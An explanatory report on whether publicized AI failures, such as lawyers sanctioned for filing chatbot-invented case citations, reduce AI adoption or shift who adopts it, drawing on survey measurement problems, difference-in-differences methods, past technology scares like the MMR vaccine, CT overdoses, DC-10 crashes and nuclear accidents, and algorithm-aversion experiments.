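# Whether Publicized AI Failures Reduce Adoption or Change Who Adopts

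## What it means for a failure to change adoption

A publicized AI failure is an error or harm involving an AI system that the press reports widely. Lawyers have supplied many of them since 2023, when a New York judge fined two attorneys in *Mata v. Avianca* over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. On November 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland attorney, partly over four AI-invented cases, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). Yet far more lawyers use AI now than in 2023. *Scaling up*, a mid-2026 survey by LexisNexis, a publisher that sells AI tools to lawyers, found that 94% of 543 UK legal professionals used AI.

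The number of court cases involving AI errors can rise whether lawyers have learned a good deal from the scandals or nothing, because it depends on how many lawyers use AI as well as on how careless each one is. Kaste (2026), in *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, wrote that as a cautionary tale, one much-reported fine "doesn't seem to have had much effect," and pointed to the researcher Damien Charlotin's worldwide tally of more than 1,200 cases. But if three times as many lawyers use AI and each is half as likely to file an invented citation, the tally still grows by half.

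Few researchers have tried to tell these apart. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that little research exists on how generative AI's errors affect attitudes and behavior.

### Six responses to a failure

Someone who reads about an AI error can respond in at least six ways, and only some of them change the number of users.

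| Response | Number of users | What a survey of use would record |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using AI | Falls | A fall |
| Delay starting | Grows more slowly than it would have | Slower growth, easily missed |
| Use AI more carefully | No change | No change |
| Hide the use | No change | A fall |
| Switch to another product | No change | No change, unless the question names products |
| Carry on as before | No change | No change |

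Stopping is easiest to see where one organization controls the technology. Uber suspended its self-driving tests within nine days of a pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) contrasts cases like this, where regulators and the public can put pressure on an identifiable company, with deepfakes, where the users are anonymous and scattered and no one can stop them all. Professional work falls between the two, since a law firm can cancel its contract for an AI tool but its lawyers can still use AI on their phones.

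*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) distinguishes an organization's choice to buy a tool, an individual's choice to consult it regularly, and reliance, which is how often that person replaces their own first judgment with the tool's. The distinction helps because a scandal could make organizations less likely to buy a tool without changing whether individuals consult it regularly. It could also leave both choices unchanged but reduce reliance, which is roughly what more careful use means.

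People commonly report using AI carefully. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans by Kelley and colleagues, 75% of those who gave a usable answer about checking AI output said they checked it at least sometimes. But some had stopped checking. One respondent checked results at first but grew more trusting over time, so extra care after a scandal may not last.

Shame is one motive for hiding AI use. A legal specialist, one of the 16 people Yu and Talwalkar interviewed, said that improper uses had made professionals so cautious that it was now "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. Such shame can lead people to stop using the tool or to stop mentioning it. Stories about general chatbots may also lead lawyers to switch to specialist tools. In the LexisNexis survey, 81% of lawyers were more comfortable with AI that draws on legal sources, up from 65% at the start of 2024. The increase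 is consistent with such switching, but LexisNexis sells these tools, and lawyers who are more comfortable with them may not buy them.

Several of these changes can happen at once, even in one office. After reading about a sanction, a law firm might ban public chatbots and buy a legal research product instead. A partner might start looking up every citation, while two associates keep using the chatbot at home without telling anyone. The firm's use of AI has changed in all these ways, but it may have the same number of AI users as the month before.

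### Counting users group by group

Some arithmetic makes the problem easier to handle. Suppose a profession divides into groups, such as large and small firms. Then:

total adoption = the sum, over all groups, of (group's share of the profession × share of the group that uses AI)

A pollster sees less than this if some users keep quiet, so each term needs a third factor:

recorded adoption = the sum, over all groups, of (group's share of the profession × share of the group that uses AI × share of those users who admit it)

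Suppose that of 100 professionals, 50 work in large firms and 50 in small ones, and 40% of each group use AI. After a scandal, AI use falls to 20% in the large firms, which have reputations and insurers to consider, and rises to 60% in the small firms, which have fewer people to share the work.

| Invented example | Users in large firms | Users in small firms | Total | Small firms' share of users |
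|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scandal | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| After the scandal | 10 | 30 | 40 | 75% |
| After, if 70% of users admit it | 7 | 21 | 28 | 75% |

Half the users in large firms have quit, and the composition of users (how they divide among groups) has shifted far toward small firms, but the true total is still 40. Someone who tracked only that total would conclude that the scandal had no effect. If users in small firms also have fewer colleagues to check a draft, 40 users could now make more errors than 40 did before. Someone who had only the survey would see a fall from 40 to 28 and wrongly conclude that three in ten users had given up AI.

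In the last row the same 70% applies to both groups, so the recorded mix is still correct. In practice, the rates may differ. If nine of the ten users in large firms admitted using AI but only 15 of the 30 in small firms did, a pollster would count 24 users and put small firms at 62.5% of them, below the true 75%.

*Underreporting of AI use* (2024), by Alex Kale, Yier Ling and Alex Imas, reports a survey of 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60% said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did. If that estimate is right, the admission factor is roughly two thirds, meaning that about a third of users don't admit to using AI. The estimate may be wrong, since people judge what others do from what they happen to notice. But when the researchers asked undergraduates to explain the gap, the students mostly pointed to shame and to worries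 about seeming incompetent, according to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?*

The factor also depends on who is asking. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 AI chatbot users (62%) said they had hidden their use from someone at some point. They told researchers what they had not told a boss or a teacher, so a confidential survey would catch some of the use that an employer's own survey misses. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the host suggested that staff might exaggerate their use where employers want AI used, and Imas agreed that context matters. The sum then needs another term for people who claim to use AI but don't.

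Even people who are willing to report their AI use can report it inaccurately. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's descriptions of their AI use with chat histories they donated. When participants listed a use among their top three, it ranked in the bottom three in their histories 40% of the time. This figure excludes asking the model subjective personal questions.

Adoption rates also depend on how firms are counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on a U.S. Census Bureau survey, found that 18% of American firms used AI around the turn of 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Rates also depend on how often someone must use AI to count as an adopter. Among the UK lawyers in the LexisNexis survey, 74% used AI weekly and 34% daily. Comparing adoption figures therefore requires knowing the group, date and frequency of use behind each one.

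The wording of a survey question can also change. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking firms about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking more broadly about AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). An analyst who compared adoption before and after a failure that month would have mistaken some of the effect of the new wording for a change in behavior.

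### The baseline

A failure's effect is the difference between actual adoption and the baseline, the adoption one would have expected had nobody publicized the failure. Even a perfect count showing more users after a failure than before therefore does not show that the failure had no effect. In the invented example, suppose both kinds of firm had been on course to reach 50%. The scandal then left the profession with ten fewer users than it would have had, even though the total never fell: 15 fewer in large firms and five more in small ones.

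Nobody can observe a baseline, and for AI it changes quickly. Models improve, so people who found them useless last year try again. Software makers build AI into products that lawyers already own, and the legal journalist Joe Patrice told Kaste that they are "forcing" it into almost everything. AI is also getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later.

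Falling prices are a confounder because they raise adoption in the same months that a scandal might be lowering it, and a simple count shows only the net result. The problem is worst for new abilities. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. A scandal that breaks soon after an impressive release therefore coincides with the fastest fall in price.

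It is less certain how much pressure cheaper AI puts on a profession. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Professionals also spend time reviewing AI output, and a cheaper model doesn't reduce that time. One in-house lawyer told LexisNexis that the review can take as long as drafting the document oneself. A scandal might even increase review time, if partners respond by demanding more checks.

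Plans that people stated before the failure can serve as a rough baseline. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. At the beginning of 2025, around 9% did, and according to the Federal Reserve, actual use by the end of June was in line with that. But plans are not always so accurate. Over 20% of firms expected to be using AI in the first half of 2026, while the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports use of between 17% and 20% from December to early May. A publicized failure would be only one of many possible causes of such a small shortfall.

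### Comparing with an unaffected group

A better method is to compare the affected group with a similar group that the failure did not affect. Justin Dimick and Andrew Ryan, in The Incidental Economist's *Methods*, explain that a plain before-and-after comparison works only if no trend was already under way. If there was one, a comparison group on the same trend shows what would have happened without the failure. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and Columbia Public Health's *Difference-in-Difference Estimation* traces its logic to the physician John Snow in the 1850s.

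Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI use among lawyers rises from 40% to 50% in the year after a courtroom scandal, while use among accountants, who had no scandal, rises from 35% to 55%. Lawyers gained 10 points and accountants gained 20, so the estimated effect of the scandal is minus 10 points, even though use among lawyers rose. The two groups can start at different levels, but the estimate assumes that without the scandal, use in both would have changed by the same amount. Jakiela (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences*, calls this assumption common trends.

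No one can prove that the two groups would have grown similarly without the scandal, though similar growth in the years before it makes that assumption more believable. The assumption is harder to defend when the groups start at very different levels of AI use. A group in which 94% already use AI can gain at most six percentage points, so its growth will seem to stall beside that of a group that started at 30%, even without a scandal. The comparison also suffers if a story about lawyers makes accountants in the comparison group wary of AI, because the method will then understate the scandal's effect.

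The worst comparison group is one that gains users as the affected group loses them. In the earlier example of large and small firms, an analyst who treated the small firms as unaffected would subtract their 20-point gain from the large firms' 20-point loss and report an effect of minus 40 points, even though the scandal left the total number of users unchanged.

The comparison can also miss a short-lived change. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared the level of risk in reports of self-driving incidents in the six months before and after events such as fatal crashes, and found no statistically significant change after a Tesla driver's death in 2016. It attributes this to the six-month window, which is long enough to include both the shock and the industry's response. Similarly, an annual survey would not show that lawyers had given up AI for a month and then gone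 back to it.

### Why a poll of attitudes does not measure use

The first data to appear after a failure are often polls about trust or worry, which measure attitudes rather than behavior. In the United States, attitudes and behavior have been diverging. AP-NORC (2026) found continued public skepticism about AI, while daily use of chatbots rose from 6% of adults in 2024 to 11% in 2026. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 69% of adults think AI will weaken the bonds between people. In the same poll, 65% had used a large language model in the past week, compared with 52% in early 2025.

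Lawyers show the same pattern. In LexisNexis's surveys of UK legal professionals, the share worried about inaccurate or fabricated AI output rose from 57% at the start of 2024 to 83% in mid-2026, while more of them were using AI.

Part of the explanation may be that awareness of AI's errors differs little between users and non-users. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and once the researchers controlled for other attitudes, users were no less likely than non-users to think it errs often. Respondents who called themselves very familiar with the technology had 2.64 times the odds of saying so as those who were not familiar with it. Some of the worry that polls record after a scandal may therefore come from heavy users who have seen AI go wrong firsthand.

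## What earlier technology scares did to use

Worry about AI and use of AI have risen together. During Britain's scare over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, by contrast, vaccination fell as worry rose. The share of mothers who thought the vaccine safe, or only slightly risky, followed much the same path as the share of children who received it. There are good records of what people did during that scare and several others, because health services count vaccinations and scans, travel agents keep bookings, and governments keep lists of nuclear reactors.

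### A false alarm about a vaccine

In February 1998 the medical journal *The Lancet* published a paper on twelve children with developmental disorders and bowel symptoms. The parents of eight of them blamed the MMR vaccine. The lead researcher, Andrew Wakefield, suggested giving the three vaccines separately until further research could rule out the combined one as a trigger. The vaccine does not cause autism, and repeated studies found no link. But in England the share of children who had received the vaccine by their second birthday fell by about eleven percentage points between 1997 and 2003, and had regained only about four of those points by 2005.

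Anderberg, Chevalier and Wadsworth (2008), in *Anatomy of a Health Scare*, examined which parents had withdrawn. The news could reach any parent in the country, so they had no unaffected group for comparison. They compared 95 English health districts and found that uptake fell faster where more parents had stayed in education until at least 19. They estimate that uptake among these more educated parents was about seven percentage points higher than among other parents before the scare, one to three points lower from 2001 to 2003, and the same by 2005, at 84%.

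Those estimates are extrapolations, since no district consists entirely of one group or the other, but a survey that followed individual children supports them. Among children due for the vaccine between autumn 2001 and autumn 2002, those with more educated mothers were 2.5 percentage points less likely to get it.

Most of the gap between the groups closed before the story became big news. BBC News published 15 online articles about it in 1998 and 1999 combined, then 20 in a single quarter of 2001. The more educated parents had begun declining the vaccine while coverage was still light, and once coverage surged, uptake in both groups fell at about the same rate. An analyst who dated the scare from the peak of coverage would therefore have missed most of the change in who was vaccinating.

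Uptake of vaccines that were not part of the scare, such as those against polio and tetanus, also fell by about six or seven percentage points more among the more educated parents than among other parents. Suspicion seems to have spread from one vaccine to childhood vaccines as a class, but not to preventive medicine generally, since cervical screening rose with education over the same years.

Chang (2018), in *Information, education, and health behaviors*, found that the MMR scare also reduced uptake of other vaccines in the United States. Because those vaccines were her comparison group, the study probably understates how far MMR uptake fell. More educated American mothers also reacted more strongly, especially in states where the media paid the controversy more attention. The education gap disappeared in Britain after researchers refuted the claim, but it persisted in the United States.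 This difference, despite the same false alarm and refutation, is a reason to be cautious about forecasting how long an effect will last.

Income mattered in a different way from education. Britain's National Health Service gave the combined MMR vaccine free, but parents could get single vaccines only from private clinics, at about £80 to £100 an injection. Depending on the disease, between 24% and 45% of parents who refused MMR bought the single vaccine. Among refusers, moving from the bottom quarter of incomes to the top raised the probability of buying single vaccines by up to 30 percentage points. Income had little or no such effect on refusal of other vaccines, which had no private alternative.

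This was displacement, the movement of users to a product with less oversight. Regulators had not licensed any single measles, mumps or rubella vaccine for general sale in the UK, and clinics had to order them for named patients. Nearly half of the parents who bought single vaccines skipped the one for mumps. Official statistics omitted private injections, so a child who had switched products looked the same as a child with no protection.

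Mothers with older children were more likely to accept the vaccine. Anderberg and colleagues suggest that these mothers found the controversy less persuasive because they had earlier experience with the vaccine. If that is right, a scare should deter newcomers more than established users, and its first visible effect will be slower growth in use.

### Overdoses from CT scanners

A CT scanner combines X-rays from many angles into a cross-section of the body. On October 8, 2009, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned hospitals that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans. The error began a year earlier, when the hospital changed a scanner's settings. The *New York Times* published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years. The FDA learned of about 385 overexposed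 patients at six hospitals, but concluded that the scanners would not have caused overdoses if the hospitals had followed the manufacturers' specifications.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, used difference-in-differences to measure how manufacturers responded. They compared patents for reducing radiation risk with patents for other features of the same kinds of device from 2005 to 2015. After 2010, patenting of the safety features rose about 110% relative to the other features.

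That figure may be too high, because a company that moved engineers from image quality to safety would lower the comparison group's patent count while raising the affected group's. Galasso and Luo repeated the analysis using technologies further from the scandal, such as medical implants, for comparison. Most of these estimates lay between 56% and 87%. The strictest, which excluded every company that patented in both fields, was 36%. The scandal clearly increased safety patenting, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the comparison group.

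New products followed the patents. FDA clearances for diagnostic devices that emit radiation rose by about 30% relative to other medical devices, and products whose summaries mentioned radiation dose accounted for most of the increase. Some of the new features were simple, such as dose displays and alerts. Others required iterative reconstruction, a different way of building the image that can cut the dose by up to 90%. Manufacturers had shelved it in the 1970s because it took 45 minutes to produce a single slice. Radiologists disliked the look of the early images and, by one estimate, needed about 90 days to get used to them. Manufacturers had known for decades how to reduce the dose, but until the accidents their customers mostly asked for sharper pictures.

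Meanwhile, doctors ordered fewer scans. In records from Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, high-radiation procedures fell by about 20% relative to procedures with little or no radiation, and they had not recovered by 2017. Yet hospitals became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners, relative to chest X-ray machines. Purchase data alone would have missed the decline in scans, since physicians order scans but managers buy the equipment.

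The evidence on scans is weaker than on patents. The number of high-radiation procedures dipped only slightly in 2010 and 2011, and the large fall began in 2012, more than two years after the first reports. Doctors may change their habits slowly, but the delay means that something else could have caused the fall. Galasso and Luo tested whether cuts in Medicare payments were responsible and found no sign that they were. They also found a steeper fall in California and Alabama, where the six hospitals were located, as one would expect if the accidents were responsible.

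General Electric made the scanners in the first cases, and the news seems to have hurt its share price but not those of the other leading manufacturers. GE and its competitors then patented more safety features. Galasso and Luo suggest that manufacturers as a whole might have benefited in the medium run from the demand for safer machines, though their evidence is not definitive. According to the later, published version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, large established companies responded with more new products than smaller ones did and adopted more of the radical safety technology.

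### Two crashes of the same aircraft

On May 25, 1979, a DC-10 airliner lost an engine from its left wing and crashed just after takeoff from Chicago. The crash killed all 271 people aboard and two on the ground, and the DC-10 was then grounded for 37 days, according to the aviation publication The Air Current. In *After the Crash*, Barnett and Lofaso (1983) used market-share data to estimate how many passengers switched to other kinds of aircraft, correcting for changes that would distort a simple before-and-after comparison. They could detect no passenger resistance to the DC-10 less than a year after the crash.

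Either passengers had never avoided the DC-10, or they had avoided it and come back. Researchers could test which was more likely after a second DC-10 crash, at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989. *The Market Response to the Sioux City DC-10 Crash* (Barnett, Menighetti and Prete, 1992) used reservations from travel agencies in five states. In the first few weeks, more than a third of the travelers who would normally have booked a DC-10 chose another aircraft. Within two months, DC-10 bookings had recovered to within 10% of the level expected without the crash. The airlines had apparently not cut DC-10 fares relative to other planes to win passengers back.

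Even a quarterly survey would have understated this one-third fall in use, because it would have averaged the worst weeks with the recovery. Most surveys of professional AI use are quarterly or less frequent, so a finding of "no effect" usually means only that no effect lasted until the next survey.

Both studies cover only passengers' choices between aircraft, and neither shows whether people flew less overall. The Air Current describes McDonnell Douglas, the DC-10's manufacturer, as still reeling in the year after the plane returned to service, even though passengers' resistance was fading or already gone by then.

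### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. No American utility ordered a reactor from that year through 2003. The accident looks less decisive when the comparison includes the orders from earlier years, which are also listed in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 | 1978 | 1979–2003 |
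|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. reactors ordered | 42 | 28 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Earlier orders cancelled | 0 | 9 | 13 | 1 | 10 | 13 | 71 |

Orders for nuclear reactors had fallen by 95% in the five years before the Three Mile Island accident. By then, utilities had cancelled 53 reactors, including seven in 1972. Those 53 were 43% of all the reactors they would cancel by 2003.

In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...*, Koomey and Hultman (2011) attribute the collapse in nuclear plant construction mainly to economics. Electricity demand grew about 7% a year until the 1973 oil shock, but only about 3% a year by the late 1970s. Utilities aimed to keep 15% to 20% more capacity than they needed at peak times, but in 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which made plants that took a decade to build extremely expensive to finance.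 A 1978 law also opened the market to independent power producers.

The accident may still have had an effect. Koomey and Hultman accept that the safety rules that followed it raised costs and delayed some plants already under construction, but they doubt that anyone will ever determine exactly how much each cause contributed. A year after the accident, TIME's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reported that five utilities had since dropped plans for nine plants. Orders stood at two in 1978 and could hardly fall further, so the accident could do most of its damage only by preventing a recovery, and nobody can observe whether orders would have recovered without it.

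The number of working reactors, by contrast, rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, because utilities were finishing plants they had ordered years earlier. When years pass between choosing a technology and using it, its use can keep growing for a decade after people stop choosing it.

Chernobyl was a far worse accident: in April 1986, a reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. In *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, Csereklyei (2013) analyzed the reactor capacity under construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009, taking energy consumption into account. She found no significant worldwide effect from Three Mile Island, but a negative effect from Chernobyl that wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. However, she cites a 2012 study by Fuhrmann that found a significant effect from both accidents.

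*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), examines which countries slowed their nuclear expansion after Chernobyl. In 15 democracies, annual growth in the number of working reactors fell by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors per country after the accident. In 19 other countries, it fell by about 0.3, or not at all, depending on the statistical model. These are before-and-after comparisons, since no country with reactors was unaffected by the news.

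Part of that drop would probably have happened without Chernobyl. By 1980, reactors took about twelve years to build, so plants that opened in the late 1980s reflected decisions from the 1970s. Makarin and colleagues stress that the number of American reactors climbed steeply until Chernobyl and then stopped growing. But according to Koomey and Hultman, utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, so the supply of new plants was going to run out at about that time anyway. Csereklyei measures capacity under construction, which is closer in time to the decision to build and so gives better evidence that Chernobyl mattered.

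Makarin and colleagues are more convincing on why the effect lasted. Chernobyl gave competitors of nuclear power an argument, and they kept using it after the news coverage had faded. Before the accident, members of Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies were no less likely than others to vote for nuclear power. Afterwards they were less likely to, particularly when the vote was close. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by the miners' unions began to speak against nuclear energy much more often.

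Official decisions also may not match what people then do. After Three Mile Island, a referendum in Sweden led to a decision to phase out nuclear power by 2010, but according to Csereklyei the government then let operators load fuel into new plants and build more. Italy did close all four of its plants after a 1987 referendum. GZERO Media (2026) noted that worldwide nuclear capacity kept rising after Chernobyl, though more slowly.

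Because fewer new reactors were being built, operators in democracies met demand by running old ones past their planned retirement dates. Makarin and colleagues found that such plants have more accidents.

### What separates lasting effects from brief ones

| Case | Nearest substitute | Who decided | Could anyone fix the fault? | Who bore the harm | How long use stayed lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
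| DC-10 | Another aircraft | Passengers, trip by trip | Yes | Mostly passengers | Mostly recovered in two months (1989) |
| MMR vaccine | Private single vaccines, or none | Parents, for each child | No fault existed | The child, as parents feared | Five years of decline, then partial recovery |
| CT scanners | Other scans, or none | Physicians | The overdoses, yes; the normal dose, partly | Patients | At least until 2017 |
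| Nuclear power after Chernobyl | Coal, oil and gas | Utilities and governments | Partly | People nearby and in other countries | Ten to thirty years in some regions, longer in others |

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of five or six features, so any ranking of the features is a judgment. Who decides, and how often, fits the durations best. A passenger who avoids a DC-10 in July has to choose again in September, when the crash is no longer in the news and DC-10s have made thousands of safe flights. A government that abandons reactors may not reconsider for a generation. Reversing an institution's decision also requires someone to propose the change and take responsibility for it.

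Substitutes seem to affect how strongly people first react to a scare more than how long the reaction lasts. Travelers could easily avoid the DC-10, so a third of them did so at once, but they could return to it just as easily. Price determines who can switch, as it did for parents who wanted single vaccines. A substitute backed by a well-funded industry may also prolong the reaction, because its suppliers have a reason to keep people worried.

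Use of a technology can stay lower even when the fault is easy to fix. Hospitals could correct their scanner settings immediately, and manufacturers soon added alerts, yet scanning stayed lower for years. This is probably because the publicity taught doctors about a second risk, the radiation from a correctly performed scan. In a 2002 survey cited by Galasso and Luo, 9% of emergency physicians believed that CT scans raise a patient's lifetime risk of cancer. In a 2012 survey, almost all the physicians who responded knew of the possible cancer risk from a head CT scan. A forecaster should therefore consider what people learned from a failure as well as whether the fault has been fixed.

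Regulators can shorten or prolong the effects of a scare. When they lifted the grounding of the DC-10, they showed passengers that they now considered the plane safe. New rules for nuclear reactors prolonged the effects by making each plant slower and more expensive to build. Reassurance alone did little for the MMR vaccine. The British government defended it throughout the scare, but uptake kept falling until 2003.

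The last feature is whether the people at risk are the ones who decide to use the technology. Airline passengers can protect themselves by booking another flight. Someone who lives downwind of a reactor can only press the government to act, which helps explain why Chernobyl's effect was larger in democracies. Physicians are in between. They choose the scan and the patient receives the radiation, but professional duty and the threat of a lawsuit give physicians a reason to avoid harming the patient.

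### How far professional AI use resembles these cases

CT scanning is the closest match to AI. With both, a trained professional uses a tool on behalf of a client or patient, who bears much of the harm from mistakes, and the professional is liable. The publicized failures also came largely from how people used the tool. Cedars-Sinai chose the wrong settings, and the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed citations they had not looked up. If AI follows the same course, a scandal should make professionals more selective about when they use it. Their employers should spend more on products with safety features, and the largest suppliers may gain the most.

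The likeness fails in four ways, and most of them point to a smaller or less visible effect for AI:

- CT scanning was an established procedure in 2009, with tens of millions of scans a year. Professional AI use is still growing fast, so an equally large effect might appear only as slower growth.
- Medicare has a billing record for every scan it pays for, and no physician can scan a patient at home. A lawyer can use a chatbot on a personal phone without leaving any record that a researcher could count.
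- A lawyer can look up a citation before filing it and so prevent the harm. Nobody can take back a dose of radiation. More careful use is therefore a more complete remedy for AI, and there is less reason to give the tool up.
- The CT accidents told many doctors something new. Most of the UK legal professionals whom LexisNexis surveyed already worry about fabricated output, so one more invented case teaches them little.

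For the individual user, AI also resembles the DC-10. Someone who distrusts one chatbot can switch to another within a minute and faces the same choice again the next day, so reactions to a single story should be strong at first but brief. However, travelers can avoid a specific type of aircraft by name, whereas people may blame "AI" in general for what one product did, as parents extended their suspicion of one vaccine to others.

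The MMR vaccine scare is the best guide to changes in who uses a product, because the group that had used the vaccine most became the group that used it least, a reversal that total uptake can conceal. It is a poor guide to recovery because MMR uptake recovered after researchers showed that the danger did not exist, whereas chatbots do invent court cases. Confidence in AI would have to return through better products or better checking.

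Nuclear power has the least in common with a chatbot subscription. The closest professional parallel to utilities' decision to stop ordering reactors is an organization-wide rule, such as a law firm's ban on AI or a court's restriction on it, which binds many people and may last long after the scandal that prompted it. The comparison is still loose, because reactor construction eventually stopped once the orders did, while a firm that bans chatbots cannot be sure that its lawyers have stopped using them.

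## How people react to an AI error they see or read about

Experiments avoid the problem of the missing baseline because researchers can choose at random who sees an error. The best-known finding from such experiments is algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms the human alternative.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey first demonstrated this in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts beside the true results, another made 15 forecasts and saw how they turned out, a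 third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, in this study and in the three others that varied what people saw. But the human forecasters' average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task, and 90% to 97% larger in a second task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better.

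People were more forgiving of their own mistakes. In the first study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the first group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own, a difference that was not statistically significant.

People bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, as in the last study, than when it was their own. Comparing separate experiments is risky, but the difference suggests that aversion is strongest in people whose own judgment the algorithm would replace, a group that includes many professionals.

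These participants had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) relaxed that rule in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They asked 288 people to forecast students' math scores and warned them that a model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule half of the forecasts, 73% did. In later studies, the size of the permitted adjustment did not affect how many people chose the model, and people who could adjust it did not lose confidence in it after it erred.

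A lawyer can edit every sentence a chatbot drafts, so the second experiment is closer to professional use than the first. That second experiment suggests that many people who learn of an error will keep the tool and change more of its output. But an invented court case is an unusually blatant error, and blatant errors seem to put people off more than equally large ones that are harder to spot.

Later research has found weaker and less consistent aversion than the 2015 result might suggest. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of two decades of experiments on consumers, combines 440 results from 76,142 participants and finds a small average effect of −0.21 standard deviations. It describes resistance to AI as fast-changing and often an artifact of how researchers study it. Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary, allows comparison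 between studies that used different scales.

Whether people prefer AI also depends on the task. MIT Sloan describes another meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, of 163 studies. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. If that pattern holds after a scandal, a lawyer might keep using AI to search thousands of documents but stop using it to advise a grieving client.

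Professional training does not clearly protect people from aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that a sample from the U.S. Military Academy rejected an automated system's correct advice at almost the same rate as the general public (44.4% and 45.1%, respectively). These rates include rejections for any reason, so they do not isolate the effect of an error. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier research in which aversion was often stronger among experts in the relevant field.

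Aversion also depends on whether people expect the algorithm to improve. In five studies with 1,167 participants, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that people used an algorithm more when it was labeled as "learning." AI companies release new models every few months, which gives users a similar reason to think that last year's fault has been fixed.

### Reading about someone else's AI

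A lawyer who reads about *Mata v. Avianca* learns of an AI failure without seeing their own tool fail. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) examined whether people judge one AI system by another's failure. They ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants and registered their plans in advance, which limits researchers' freedom to select favorable results.

In the first study, participants read an article, based on a real one, about a disabled woman in Arkansas who lost 24 of her 56 weekly hours of home care. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and the other half read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person working for the state of Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. The researchers repeated the design with other stories and other kinds of participants.

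| Failure in the story | Participants | Expected error, another algorithm | Expected error, another person | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 recruited online | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security payments | 300, representative of the U.S. | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Fraud accusations | 202 with technology training or jobs | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
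| Unemployment benefits | 502 recruited online | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |

A difference of 0.35 means that roughly 64% of people who read about an algorithm gave a higher rating than the average person who read about a human. The effect was about the same size among people who worked or had trained in technology. In the study of 502 people, participants who scored high on a 16-question AI quiz generalized as much as those who scored low.

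Longoni and colleagues attribute the effect to how people think about groups. People tend to see outsiders as more alike than members of their own group, and they treat AI systems as outsiders. Participants rated how similar the algorithms doing this kind of work were to one another at an average of 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people doing the same work. In a statistical analysis, this perceived similarity accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected errors.

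If that account is right, telling people that AI systems differ should shrink the gap, and it did in a study of 403 people. Participants who read that states used different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common, expected about as many errors from another algorithm (4.64) as from another person (4.45). Without that information, the ratings were 5.28 and 4.39. The first group was told outright that the algorithms would be hard to group together, so an advertisement making the same point might persuade fewer people.

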